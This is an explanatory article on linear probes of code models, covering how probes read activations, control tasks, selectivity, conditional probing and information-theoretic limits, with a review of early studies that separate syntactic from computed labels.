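# Telling grammar from computation in linear probes of code models

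## What a linear probe reads in a code model

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they contain information about a property of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a researcher can place one at every layer and take a reading without changing the network. Others have since applied the method to code models, which are language models trained largely on source code. *LPASS* (2025) gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of a property to probe for, *AST-Probe* (2022) tries to recover a program's whole grammatical structure, and more recent work tries to predict whether code is correct or secure.

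In ordinary programs, the wording and layout of the code correlate closely with what it does. For example, lines inside a loop tend to run several times, and lines under a condition sometimes do not run at all. Code models readily encode wording and layout, so a probe can score well on a question about a program's behaviour by detecting only these features.

### A six-line program

The Python function below adds up those numbers in a list that exceed 2.

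```
1  def total(ns):
2      x = 0
3      for n in ns:
4          if n > 2:
5              x = x + n
6      return x
```

A parser turns this text into a syntax tree, which records how constructs are nested. The assignment on line 5 is inside the `if`, which is inside the `for`, which is inside the function body. A data-flow graph records where values come from. The `x` that line 6 returns may come from line 2 or line 5, so the graph has an edge for each possibility. Software tools can compute both from the text alone.

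Execution state is the set of values that the program's variables hold at a given step of a run, so it depends on the input as well as the program. On the list [1, 3, 5], `x` holds 0 until the loop gets to the 3, then holds 3, then 8. On [1, 2], it stays at 0 and line 5 never runs. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, call the sequence of states in one run a trace, and they take a program's meaning to be the collection of all its traces, so a single run shows only part of that meaning.

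### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Here `for`, `x` and `+` would usually be one token each, while a longer name may become several. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) gives the example of `getStatus`, which splits into `get` and `Status`. The model then looks up a vector, often a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors make up the embedding layer, or layer 0. The look-up doesn't depend on context, so the `x` in `return x` starts with the same vector as the `x` just before the plus sign on line 5.

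The transformer layers come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe them in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After layer ℓ the vector at a given position is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ)

where h(0) is the token's embedding and u(k) is whatever layer k added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out the same sum in finer detail, with a separate term for each component of each layer. Those components are of two sorts. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The vector at `x` on line 5 can thus reflect the `for` two lines above it only once an attention head has run.

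Because the residual stream is a sum, the original embedding tends to stay in it. Elhage and colleagues note that information added by one layer persists unless a later layer deletes it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore detect little more than the token's identity, so careful studies also fit the same probe on layer 0 as an embedding baseline. Syntax is also available early. Yin et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that probes predicted a syntax-tree node's type most accurately from the earliest layers of the code models they studied.

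The order of the text also limits what a probe can read. In models that generate text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If a prompt gives the function first and the list [1, 3, 5] afterwards, the vectors inside the function can't contain any information about that list, so a probe for the value of `x` has to read a later position.

### Fitting a probe and scoring it

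To fit a probe, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs the frozen model over many programs, and stores the vector h at that layer and position with a label y for each example. An example may be a whole program, a line or a single token.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which token positions it reads. Two common choices are the last token and an average over all the program's tokens. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using a close relative of the linear probe to pick the correct program out of four candidates. On BigCodeBench, whose Python tasks call external libraries, averaging reached 71–77% accuracy across four models and the last token 48–54%. On HumanEval, which has simpler Python problems, the last token did better, at 65–75% against 50–64%. Some studies read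 a position before any code exists. For example, *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code the model goes on to write will work and be secure.

For a yes-or-no label, the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the label is "yes", w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that minimise

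−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

over the N training examples. The first part penalises confident wrong answers. The second discourages large weights, and the researcher tunes its strength α on separate data, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). With more than two classes, softmax(Wh + b) takes the place of σ, and for a numerical label an ordinary linear regression will do. In each case the probe can only weigh the numbers in h and add them up. This restriction is deliberate, since a more flexible classifier might work out the answer by itself from raw ingredients. A linear probe can still memorise to some extent, and researchers measure how much with control tasks, which have random labels.

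The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out from training. Splitting the data needs care because code is full of near-copies. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) is a good example of current practice. The researchers recorded the residual stream of two models working as coding agents, which edited real codebases and ran tests over dozens of steps. They fitted logistic regression at five depths between layer 1 and layer 40, and kept all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split.

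Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. The simplest comparison is the base rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Excluding spaces and line breaks, the program above has 26 tokens, five of them keywords (`def`, `for`, `in`, `if`, `return`), so always answering "not a keyword" is right 81% of the time.

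AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), doesn't reward a probe for always giving the more common answer, as accuracy can. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Silva and colleagues' study of agents, more than 92% of one benchmark's labels for whether the current code parsed were "yes". Always answering "yes" would have been over 92% accurate, but the probes' AUROC stayed below 0.60. For whether the code passed its tests, AUROC reached 0.83.

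### Three kinds of label

The procedure is the same for every label, so the meaning of a result depends largely on what the label describes. Labels for the six-line program can be lexical (which token is present), structural (where something sits in the syntax tree) or computed (what happens in a run).

| Kind | Question | On [1, 3, 5] | On [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Is the first token of line 3 a keyword? | yes | yes |
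| Structural | Is line 5 inside a loop? | yes | yes |
| Computed | Does line 5 run? | yes | no |
| Computed | What value does `x` hold at line 6? | 8 | 0 |

Only the computed answers change with the input, and obtaining them requires running the program. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark of code reasoning, uses Python's execution tracing to record the values of all variables during a run. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) prompts models to state whether a branch is taken and what values a loop's variables hold. Either kind of record could supply labels for a probe.

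A label counts as computed here only if neither single tokens nor syntax predict it above the base rate. A label obtained by running the program can fail this test. Suppose every example in a dataset compares `n` with 2. A 3 or a 5 in the input then shows that line 5 runs, so a probe can predict the label from that token alone. Varying the threshold between examples removes this shortcut, because the label then depends on comparing two numbers.

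A similar problem arises with the value of a variable. The answer 0 can be copied from line 2, but 8 appears nowhere in the program or the list. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports probes for the final value of a variable in real Python programs, on four code models. For three of the four, the probe did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as a guess over the whole vocabulary. But a guess among only the values visible in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and the probes did only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as that. Whether this looks like a success depends on the base rate, and the stricter one seems more appropriate.

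### When a "semantic" label is a structural one

A researcher who wants a label about behaviour might choose "does this line run more than once?". When the function runs on [1, 3, 5], line 3, the loop header, runs four times, because it runs once more to find that the list has ended. Line 4 runs three times, line 5 runs twice, and lines 2 and 6 run once. For lines 2 to 6, the answers are therefore no, yes, yes, yes, no, which are also the answers to "is this line part of a loop?".

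If the whole dataset were like this, the two probes would be trained on the same activations and the same labels. They would end up with the same weights and the same test score, so we couldn't tell from the result which property they had detected. In practice the labels would sometimes disagree, but if they agree on 97 of every 100 lines, a probe that detects only loops still scores 97% on the semantic label. The input [1, 2] separates the two labels, because line 5 is still in the loop but no longer runs.

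Published labels can be like this too. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested code models on relations they classed as semantic, including control dependence (whether one statement decides if another runs) and data dependence. They took these relations from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Calling such relations semantic is standard in program analysis. But in the function above, line 5 is control-dependent on line 4 because it is nested under line 4, and the syntax tree already records that nesting. Early returns and `break` statements can make a statement depend on one it isn't nested under, so how often dependence matches nesting depends on the code in the dataset. Data dependence is similarly tied to variable names. In this function, every assignment to `x` can reach every later use of `x`, so matching the names is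 enough to recover the data-dependence edges.

### Two questions, and why they matter

A high probe score on a code model does not show whether the tokens or the syntax supplied the label, nor whether training taught the model to compute it.

Whether syntax determines a label and whether the model had to learn it are separate questions. Syntax determines whether a line is inside a loop, but a model may well have had to learn to track this. Conversely, a probe might recover a label that no simple reading of the text would give, even if training contributed nothing. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. Jin and Rinard raise a related worry about code, that the model's activations might hold only a record of the program's text, which the probe learns to interpret.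 Belinkov points out that a probe's score also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

People now propose using probes to detect faulty or insecure code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) suggests running one as a reviewer over the output of coding agents. Its probes reached an AUROC of 0.77–0.85 on code from the same dataset as their training examples. On real vulnerabilities of types absent from training, they scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026), probes distinguished types of vulnerability from one another with a median AUROC of 0.877, but distinguished vulnerable from secure code with an AUROC of 0.648 at best. One plausible reason is that a buffer overflow and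 a database injection involve quite different vocabulary, while a vulnerable function and its repair may differ by only a few tokens.

A probe's accuracy can also come partly from cruder cues. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a task would pass. Style may be another cue. Ribeiro and colleagues show two programs for the same task, where the correct one uses a compact list comprehension and the faulty one uses a loop with an accumulator. A detector that learned to prefer comprehensions would do well on such pairs but fail when the faulty code used a comprehension.

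Their results suggest that this risk is real but may be only part of the explanation. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 52% to 22%, about the level of chance, when they fitted the detector on simple tasks written by a language model instead of on BigCodeBench itself. In a separate experiment, however, accuracy hardly changed when they added rewritten versions of faulty programs to the fitting data, keeping the fault but changing the surface form.

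## What probe accuracy can and cannot prove

A language model computes its activations from the input text and nothing else, so whatever a probe finds in them was already in the text in some form. Information theory states this exactly. Let T be the label, S the text and R the activations. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, which is 1 bit for an even yes-or-no question, and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the text. Their difference is the mutual information:

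I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

The data-processing inequality holds that no function f can increase this quantity:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's activations are a function of the input text, so they can't hold information about a label that the text lacks. If a prompt contains both the function `total` and the list [1, 3, 5], the text fixes every value in the run. For any label T about execution state, H(T | S) is therefore zero given the text S, even before the model runs. If the prompt leaves out the list, no probe on any layer can recover the final value of `x`, except by guessing at likely inputs.

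### Presence and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the argument a step further. Suppose that no two texts ever produce the same activations. Then an inverse function exists that turns activations back into text, and the inequality applies in both directions:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(R)) = I(T; S)

The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts give different activations, and considered this a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved it for standard left-to-right transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one over the random starting weights, and after any finite number of training steps, different prompts give different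 vectors at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors from 100,000 prompts, some of them Python code, and found no two the same.

The activations determine a single input, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly with an algorithm that tries candidate tokens at each position until the model's activations match. This took 28 seconds on average for 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small. But the algorithm needs the model and the vectors at every position, whereas a linear probe usually gets one vector and can only take weighted sums of its entries. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the difficulty lies in computing the input efficiently.

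What a probe measures, then, is how easily one kind of classifier can extract the label. Pimentel and colleagues initially drew a different lesson. They defined probing as estimating I(T; R), and a probe's average loss (in bits) can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty:

loss = H(T | R) + estimation error, where the error is never negative

On this view, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is, and there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer. They saw that this undermines probing, because a perfect probe would only measure how far the text determines the label, which is a fact about the language rather than the model.

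Their own experiments compared BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But BERT gave a higher estimate of that information in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish its estimate was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. They attributed such shortfalls to finite training data and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposed one, which measures what a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure, so processing can make a text more informative.

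Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, limit the classifier instead of the data. They give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted version but is much less useful to a reader without the key. Building on earlier work by Xu and colleagues, they fix a family V of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones, and define

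H_V(T | R) = the lowest expected loss that any classifier in V achieves from R

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Computation can create this usable information. Suppose a program contains the line `if a != b:`, where `a` and `b` are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The text determines whether the branch runs, so it holds 1 bit about the label. But no weighted sum of `a` and `b` separates the two unequal pairs from the two equal ones, so a linear probe given the two values can do no better than answer "50%" every time, and the usable information is zero. If a layer has compared the values and written the result to the residual stream, a linear probe can read it off and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Linear probes are therefore a sensible way to find computed labels, although a layer with random weights may also happen to mix the two values in a way that helps the probe.

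### Control tasks and selectivity

The probe may also raise the score by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. Before training, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence of that word. In a code version, `x` might get the label "yes" on lines 2, 5 and 6, and `for` might get "no". These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. It has to guess the labels of words that never occurred in training, which limits how high it can score.

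Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these figures, in percent, on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |

Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. The two probes therefore have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the one with the hidden layer could have reached much of its score by memorising which tag goes with which word. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

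The control score also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe did slightly worse on real tags (96.6%) but had a selectivity of 31.4, so it must have scored only about 65% on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from that layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. This doubt seems justified, since any word-by-word lookup is easier when the activations keep words clearly distinct.

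Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on several grounds:

- Giving each word a single label removes ambiguity. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it is always one or the other, so the task doesn't resemble natural language.
- The ideal solution is trivial. A lookup table that returns the label seen in training, and the most common label for new words, needs no learned parameters at all.
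- Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, yet memorising words is a real part of knowing a language.
- Where Hewitt and Liang found a less selective probe misleading, Pimentel and colleagues think the remedy is a better probe, because a weaker one makes more errors overall.

The third objection is weaker when the aim is to find out what a program does. The researcher then wants to rule out a probe that has memorised which labels tend to go with `for` and `while`, and a control task gives some idea of how well the probe could do this. The first objection matters more for code, because a control task measures the memorising of single words, while many shortcuts in code depend on how tokens are arranged.

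Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer an alternative to selectivity. They measure how many bits one person would need to send all the labels to another who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both people retrain the same probe and use it to compress the next. The total is smaller when the probe can learn the rule from few examples. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), which gives a negative selectivity. Yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Description length thus separates a regular pattern from a memorised list even where accuracy does not. But it can't distinguish one regular pattern from another, so it doesn't rule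 out a probe that relies on a very regular pattern such as "lines inside loops run more than once".

### Random labels that nothing can memorise

Many studies use a simpler control that shuffles the labels across examples. Two occurrences of `x` may then have different labels, and a held-out example's label has no connection to anything the probe saw in training. A large network may fit the shuffled training labels perfectly, but any probe will score at about chance on held-out examples. If the labels are evenly balanced, the control therefore subtracts about 50 points from every probe's accuracy, whether the probe is linear or has a million parameters. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels will have a selectivity of about 90 − 50 = 40 points.

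A control task can follow Hewitt and Liang's recipe and still give a probe nothing useful to memorise. In *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT's vectors show which sentence patterns a verb allows. For the control, they gave each verb a fixed random label, but each verb was a single example and the test verbs did not occur in training, so memorising the training labels could not help on the test set. Their linear probe had an accuracy of 0.985 and a selectivity of 0.420, so it scored 0.565 on the control. About 29% of the verbs had the label "yes", and random guessing in that proportion would be right 58% of the time. The slightly lower selectivity of their larger probes (0.397) is therefore weak evidence that those probes memorise more.

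A control task in the original sense needs units that recur, such as tokens, variable names or library calls. Probes on code will often lack such units, because each example is frequently a whole line or program. Few of these recur exactly, so assigning one random label per distinct program is nearly the same as assigning one per example.

Descriptions of control tasks don't always distinguish the two versions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property. If the labels are shuffled across examples, high selectivity means only that the probe beat chance. If each word keeps one random label, it means the probe did better than it could by memorising random labels for words. Neither result identifies the property the probe detected.

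### Why random labels miss a structural confound

In the earlier loop example, a probe that detects only loops scores 97% on "does this line run more than once?". Its control score comes from random labels, so it will be the same whether the researcher meant to study loops or behaviour. If the control score is 60%, selectivity is 37 points in both cases.

Adding more random labels would not show whether the probe relies on syntax or behaviour. Randomising the labels destroys their relation to both, so the comparison can only show that the probe used some real pattern. That pattern could be loop membership, which is present in the activations and predicts the label on new programs.

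Shuffling only some of the labels' structure away can make a better control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control, following Hewitt and Liang, gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels, but only among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position, so a probe that detects only position should score equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the study's main layers scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

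The same design would work for the loop example. If a researcher shuffled the "runs more than once" labels separately among lines inside loops and lines outside them, a probe that detects only loops would score about 97% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. But the researcher has to think of the confound first, and this shuffle would not control for others, such as line length.

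### Conditional probing

Conditional probing also requires the researcher to specify the confound, but it can handle many features at once. Researchers usually compare activations with a baseline by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can mislead when the activations and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. If the activations encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, they would score below the word embedding, because most words aren't ambiguous, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the activations add nothing.

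Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline B, such as the token's vector at layer 0.
2. Train a probe on B alone, with zeros in place of the activations, and record its loss on held-out data. This estimates H_V(T | B).
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on B and the activations R together, and record its loss. This estimates H_V(T | B, R).
4. Subtract the second loss from the first.

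The result, I_V(R → T | B), is the number of bits that the activations add to what the probe could already get from the baseline. Both probes have access to B, so the result doesn't depend on whether the activations also encode B. In theory the result is never negative, because the second probe could always ignore the activations, but on a finite sample it can be negative if the second probe overfits.

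When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the embedding layer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, they found that the part-of-speech information the embedding lacks persists into the deeper layers, and only the part it already supplies fades. Ordinary baseline comparisons had suggested that part-of-speech information fades overall in the later layers. Conditioning also shrank the gap between ELMo's first and second layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02, but it did not change the trend across RoBERTa's layers for named entities or sentiment.

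The result of conditional probing depends on what B contains. In the loop example, suppose that half of all lines run more than once, and that loop membership correctly predicts whether a line does so for 97% of the lines in each half. Knowing loop membership then reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.19 bits. Suppose also that a probe on the token's embedding alone has a loss of 0.90 bits, and that the token adds no information once loop membership is known. The table shows the results for two hypothetical models, one whose activations record only loop membership and one whose activations record whether the line actually runs more than once.

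| Baseline | Model that records only loops | Model that records behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71 | 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 |
| Token embedding and loop membership | 0.19 − 0.19 = 0 | 0.19 − 0 = 0.19 |

When the baseline includes only the token, both models show a large gain, and a researcher who measured 0.71 bits could easily take it as evidence about behaviour. Adding loop membership to the baseline reduces the first model's gain to zero. With that baseline, even a model that tracked behaviour perfectly could gain no more than 0.19 bits on this dataset. All of the evidence comes from the few lines where the two labels disagree, so the dataset needs enough of them.

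### The context-only hypothesis

In their experiments on words, Hewitt and colleagues put only the word's own layer 0 vector in the baseline, leaving out the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) had already argued in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that the surrounding words could explain a great deal. A word's vector may contain a compressed record of its neighbours, and the probe could learn the task from that record. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and think a study should be able to reject it before claiming to have found linguistic structure. People often take a probe's success as proof that the model worked out the relations between words, because they assume a probe on one word's vector can't do so itself.

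To test for such a record, they trained small classifiers to name a word's neighbours from its BERT vector alone, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. Accuracy reached 62.3% for the next word and 51.2% for the previous one, compared with at most 12% from the embedding layer. For words two and three places away, it peaked at 24.2% and 14.7%. Requiring an exact match makes the test strict, because a similar word would often be just as useful to the probe. The immediate neighbours were easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and more distant ones from layers 5 and 6. If a syntax-tree node's type depends mainly on the adjacent tokens, this might also help explain why Yin and colleagues predicted it best from the earliest layers of code models.

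Kunz and Kuhlmann then consider the usual baselines and argue that none can reject the hypothesis. Random word vectors and random labels only test how much a probe can memorise. The embedding layer has no information about neighbouring words, so activations could beat it just by containing some. An untrained network mixes in the context, which makes it a stronger baseline, but a trained network might beat it by preserving more information about the same words. Weakening the probe doesn't rule out the hypothesis either. If BERT had the grammatical relations ready-made, its advantage over the embedding layer should be greatest when the probe has few examples to learn from. In their tests on relations between pairs of words, the embedding layer did better with up to 512 or 1,024 examples, depending on the task, and BERT's sixth layer only overtook it with more.

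When the baseline in conditional probing is only the word's own embedding, the gain from adding the activations includes everything they contain about neighbouring words. The gain therefore can't show whether the activations contain more than a record of context. Adding the neighbours' embeddings to the baseline tests the linear version of this context-only hypothesis. If the activations held only a linear record of those words, they would add nothing to a linear probe, so a clear gain would reject that version.

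The baseline has to cover every token that might matter, and in code a loop header can be dozens of tokens before the line in question. Twenty embeddings of 4,000 numbers each would give the probe 80,000 inputs, which might make it overfit so badly that the baseline looks weaker than it is. A few parser features, such as nesting depth and the type of the enclosing construct, would be far more compact but would cover only what the researcher chose to include.

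The probe family also matters. In the `if a != b:` example, a linear probe with both values in its baseline still has a loss of 1 bit. Adding activations that contain the result of the comparison brings the loss to zero, so those activations hold more than a linear record of the two values. A probe with a hidden layer can do the comparison itself from the baseline, and the gain disappears. Both measurements are correct, because the gain depends on what each probe can compute from the baseline.

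No probe can reject the hypothesis in its widest form, because all activations are a function of the context. Jin and Rinard come close to this form when they worry that a code model might hold only a record of the program's text. To make the hypothesis testable, a researcher has to specify which parts of the text the record covers and what kind of classifier may read it. Conditional probing can then test that version, which the baselines Kunz and Kuhlmann reviewed cannot do, but it doesn't rule out versions with a richer record or a stronger classifier.

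### Rebuilding activations from named features

All the methods so far predict a label from activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do the reverse with what they call an encoding probe. They describe each token by a set of named features and fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from them. They then remove one group of features, refit, and measure how much the share of unexplained variance in the activations increases. If it increases when they remove the syntactic features but keep the lexical ones, syntax contributes something that the lexical features don't.

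For BERT, Shen and colleagues used parts of speech, grammatical relations, tree depth and word position as syntactic features, and fastText vectors as lexical ones. Removing either group made the prediction worse, and removing the lexical group had the larger effect. This counts against the idea that syntax is readable from BERT only because it correlates with particular words. One advantage of the method over conditional probing is that it puts several groups of features on one scale. Scores from two ordinary probes for different labels aren't comparable.

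It also showed that a property can be easy to decode and yet account for very little of the variance in the activations. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers with better-than-baseline accuracy, but in the encoding probe these sounds explained almost none of the variance in those layers.

Shen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the size of each contribution, because larger groups of features tend to explain more. When they compressed the lexical features of one speech model from 100 numbers to 25, only about 57% of the contribution remained. The method also shares the main weakness of conditional probing, which is that a feature can get credit for something correlated with it that the researcher left out.

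They tested text and speech models but not code models. For code, the features might include the token, its place in the syntax tree and the values of variables during a run. The researcher would remove the run-time values to see whether the prediction got worse. A negative result would be hard to interpret. Whether a branch runs is a yes-or-no fact, which might affect only one direction among thousands in the residual stream. A linear probe could read that fact perfectly even if it explained a negligible share of the variance.

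## Early probing studies of code models and the labels they used

The first probing studies of code models, from 2021 to 2024, used few of these controls. They sorted their tasks into levels such as surface, syntactic, structural and semantic, according to what the researchers hoped to measure, but a probe may have had an easier way to predict the labels. It therefore helps to ask how the researchers produced each label and what the simplest rule for predicting it would be.

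Most of the models had between about 80 and 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Many were relatives of BERT that processed a whole function at once instead of from left to right. CodeBERT learned from code in six programming languages and its documentation, and GraphCodeBERT also learned from data-flow graphs.

### Misspelled types and three other tasks

In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) fitted linear probes for four tasks on Java methods. Each task had 10,000 examples, split equally among its classes.

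- **Code length (surface):** which of five ranges contains the number of tokens?
- **Node tagging (syntactic):** which of 20 syntax-tree labels does a token have?
- **Cyclomatic complexity (structural):** how many independent paths run through the method, on a scale from 0 to 9?
- **Invalid types (semantic):** does the method contain a misspelled type name, such as `flaot` for `float`?

They compared three code models with ordinary BERT, which had learned only from English text. Accuracies are in percent:

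| Model | Length | Node tag | Complexity | Invalid type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rate | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

Karmakar and Robbes made the "semantic" label by swapping neighbouring letters in the name of a primitive type. The result still parses, because `flaot` could be the name of a class, so syntax alone doesn't reveal the label. But the label doesn't depend on what the program does either. Java has eight primitive types, and swapping one pair of neighbouring letters in their names produces only 29 new strings, so checking for those strings would solve such a task almost perfectly. The tokens also differ, since a tokenizer that has a single token for `float` will usually have to split `flaot`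 into fragments that are rare in correct code. This is lexical leakage, where a probe can predict the label from which tokens appear, without combining them.

BERT's 86.85% fits this explanation, because several type names, including `short`, `long`, `float` and `double`, are English words whose correct spelling BERT had seen. GraphCodeBERT's probe did better with 100 training examples than BERT's did with 10,000, so training on code clearly made the misspellings much easier for a probe to detect. But that isn't evidence that GraphCodeBERT represents what types mean. A test of that might use correctly spelled code that assigns text to an integer variable.

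Karmakar and Robbes also plotted accuracy by layer. The point at layer 0 shows the naive rate (50% for invalid types), although it looks like the score of a probe on the embeddings. A probe on the average of the token embeddings would probably have scored far higher, because the fragments of `flaot` already have their own embeddings.

In most code, cyclomatic complexity is the number of branching points plus one, so `total`, with one `for` and one `if`, has a complexity of 3. (A scale that starts at 0 presumably leaves out the one.) Karmakar and Robbes thought it might be hard to predict from the sequence of tokens, but counting tokens such as `if`, `for`, `while` and `case` gives nearly the exact answer, and would easily beat the best probe's 46.70%. The low score therefore shows that a linear probe couldn't get an exact count from the models' activations, not that control flow was too difficult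 for the models.

### Eight tasks, each with its own baseline

Troshin and Chirkova improved on this design by giving every task a simple baseline of its own. They fitted linear probes to five code models and BERT, on eight tasks:

- For a token's path from the root of the syntax tree, the baseline was the most common path for that token.
- For the depth of the tree, it was a regression on the number of tokens.
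- For data-flow edges between two tokens, it was the most common answer for that pair of tokens.
- For whether a variable is declared at the point of use, it was always "yes".
- The other four tasks were recovering a variable's hidden name, spotting a wrongly used variable, judging readability, and telling accepted from rejected contest submissions. Here the baseline was a bag of words, a linear classifier that sees how often each token occurs but not in what order.

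The models beat these baselines on every task, by clear margins on syntax and scope. For the declaration task, Troshin and Chirkova inserted a statement that prints a variable at a random place after its declaration. In Java, a variable stops existing at the closing brace of the block that declares it, so the label depends on how the braces match up. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, later put the accuracy of always answering "yes" at 90%. The probe on the code model CodeT5 was wrong only 1.4% of the time, about one-seventh as often as that baseline. This is good evidence that CodeT5 represents a structural property, since a list of tokens doesn't show which braces match.

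The contest task is the only one of the eight whose label depends on running the program. All its programs attempt the same Codeforces problem, which amounts to checking whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. Troshin and Chirkova collected 550 accepted and 384 wrong submissions in Python. The probe on the larger version of the PLBART model was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "accepted". But the bag of words came very close to the models, and BERT did about as well as the models trained on code. Since there is only one problem, correct solutions may simply tend to use certain functions and operators.

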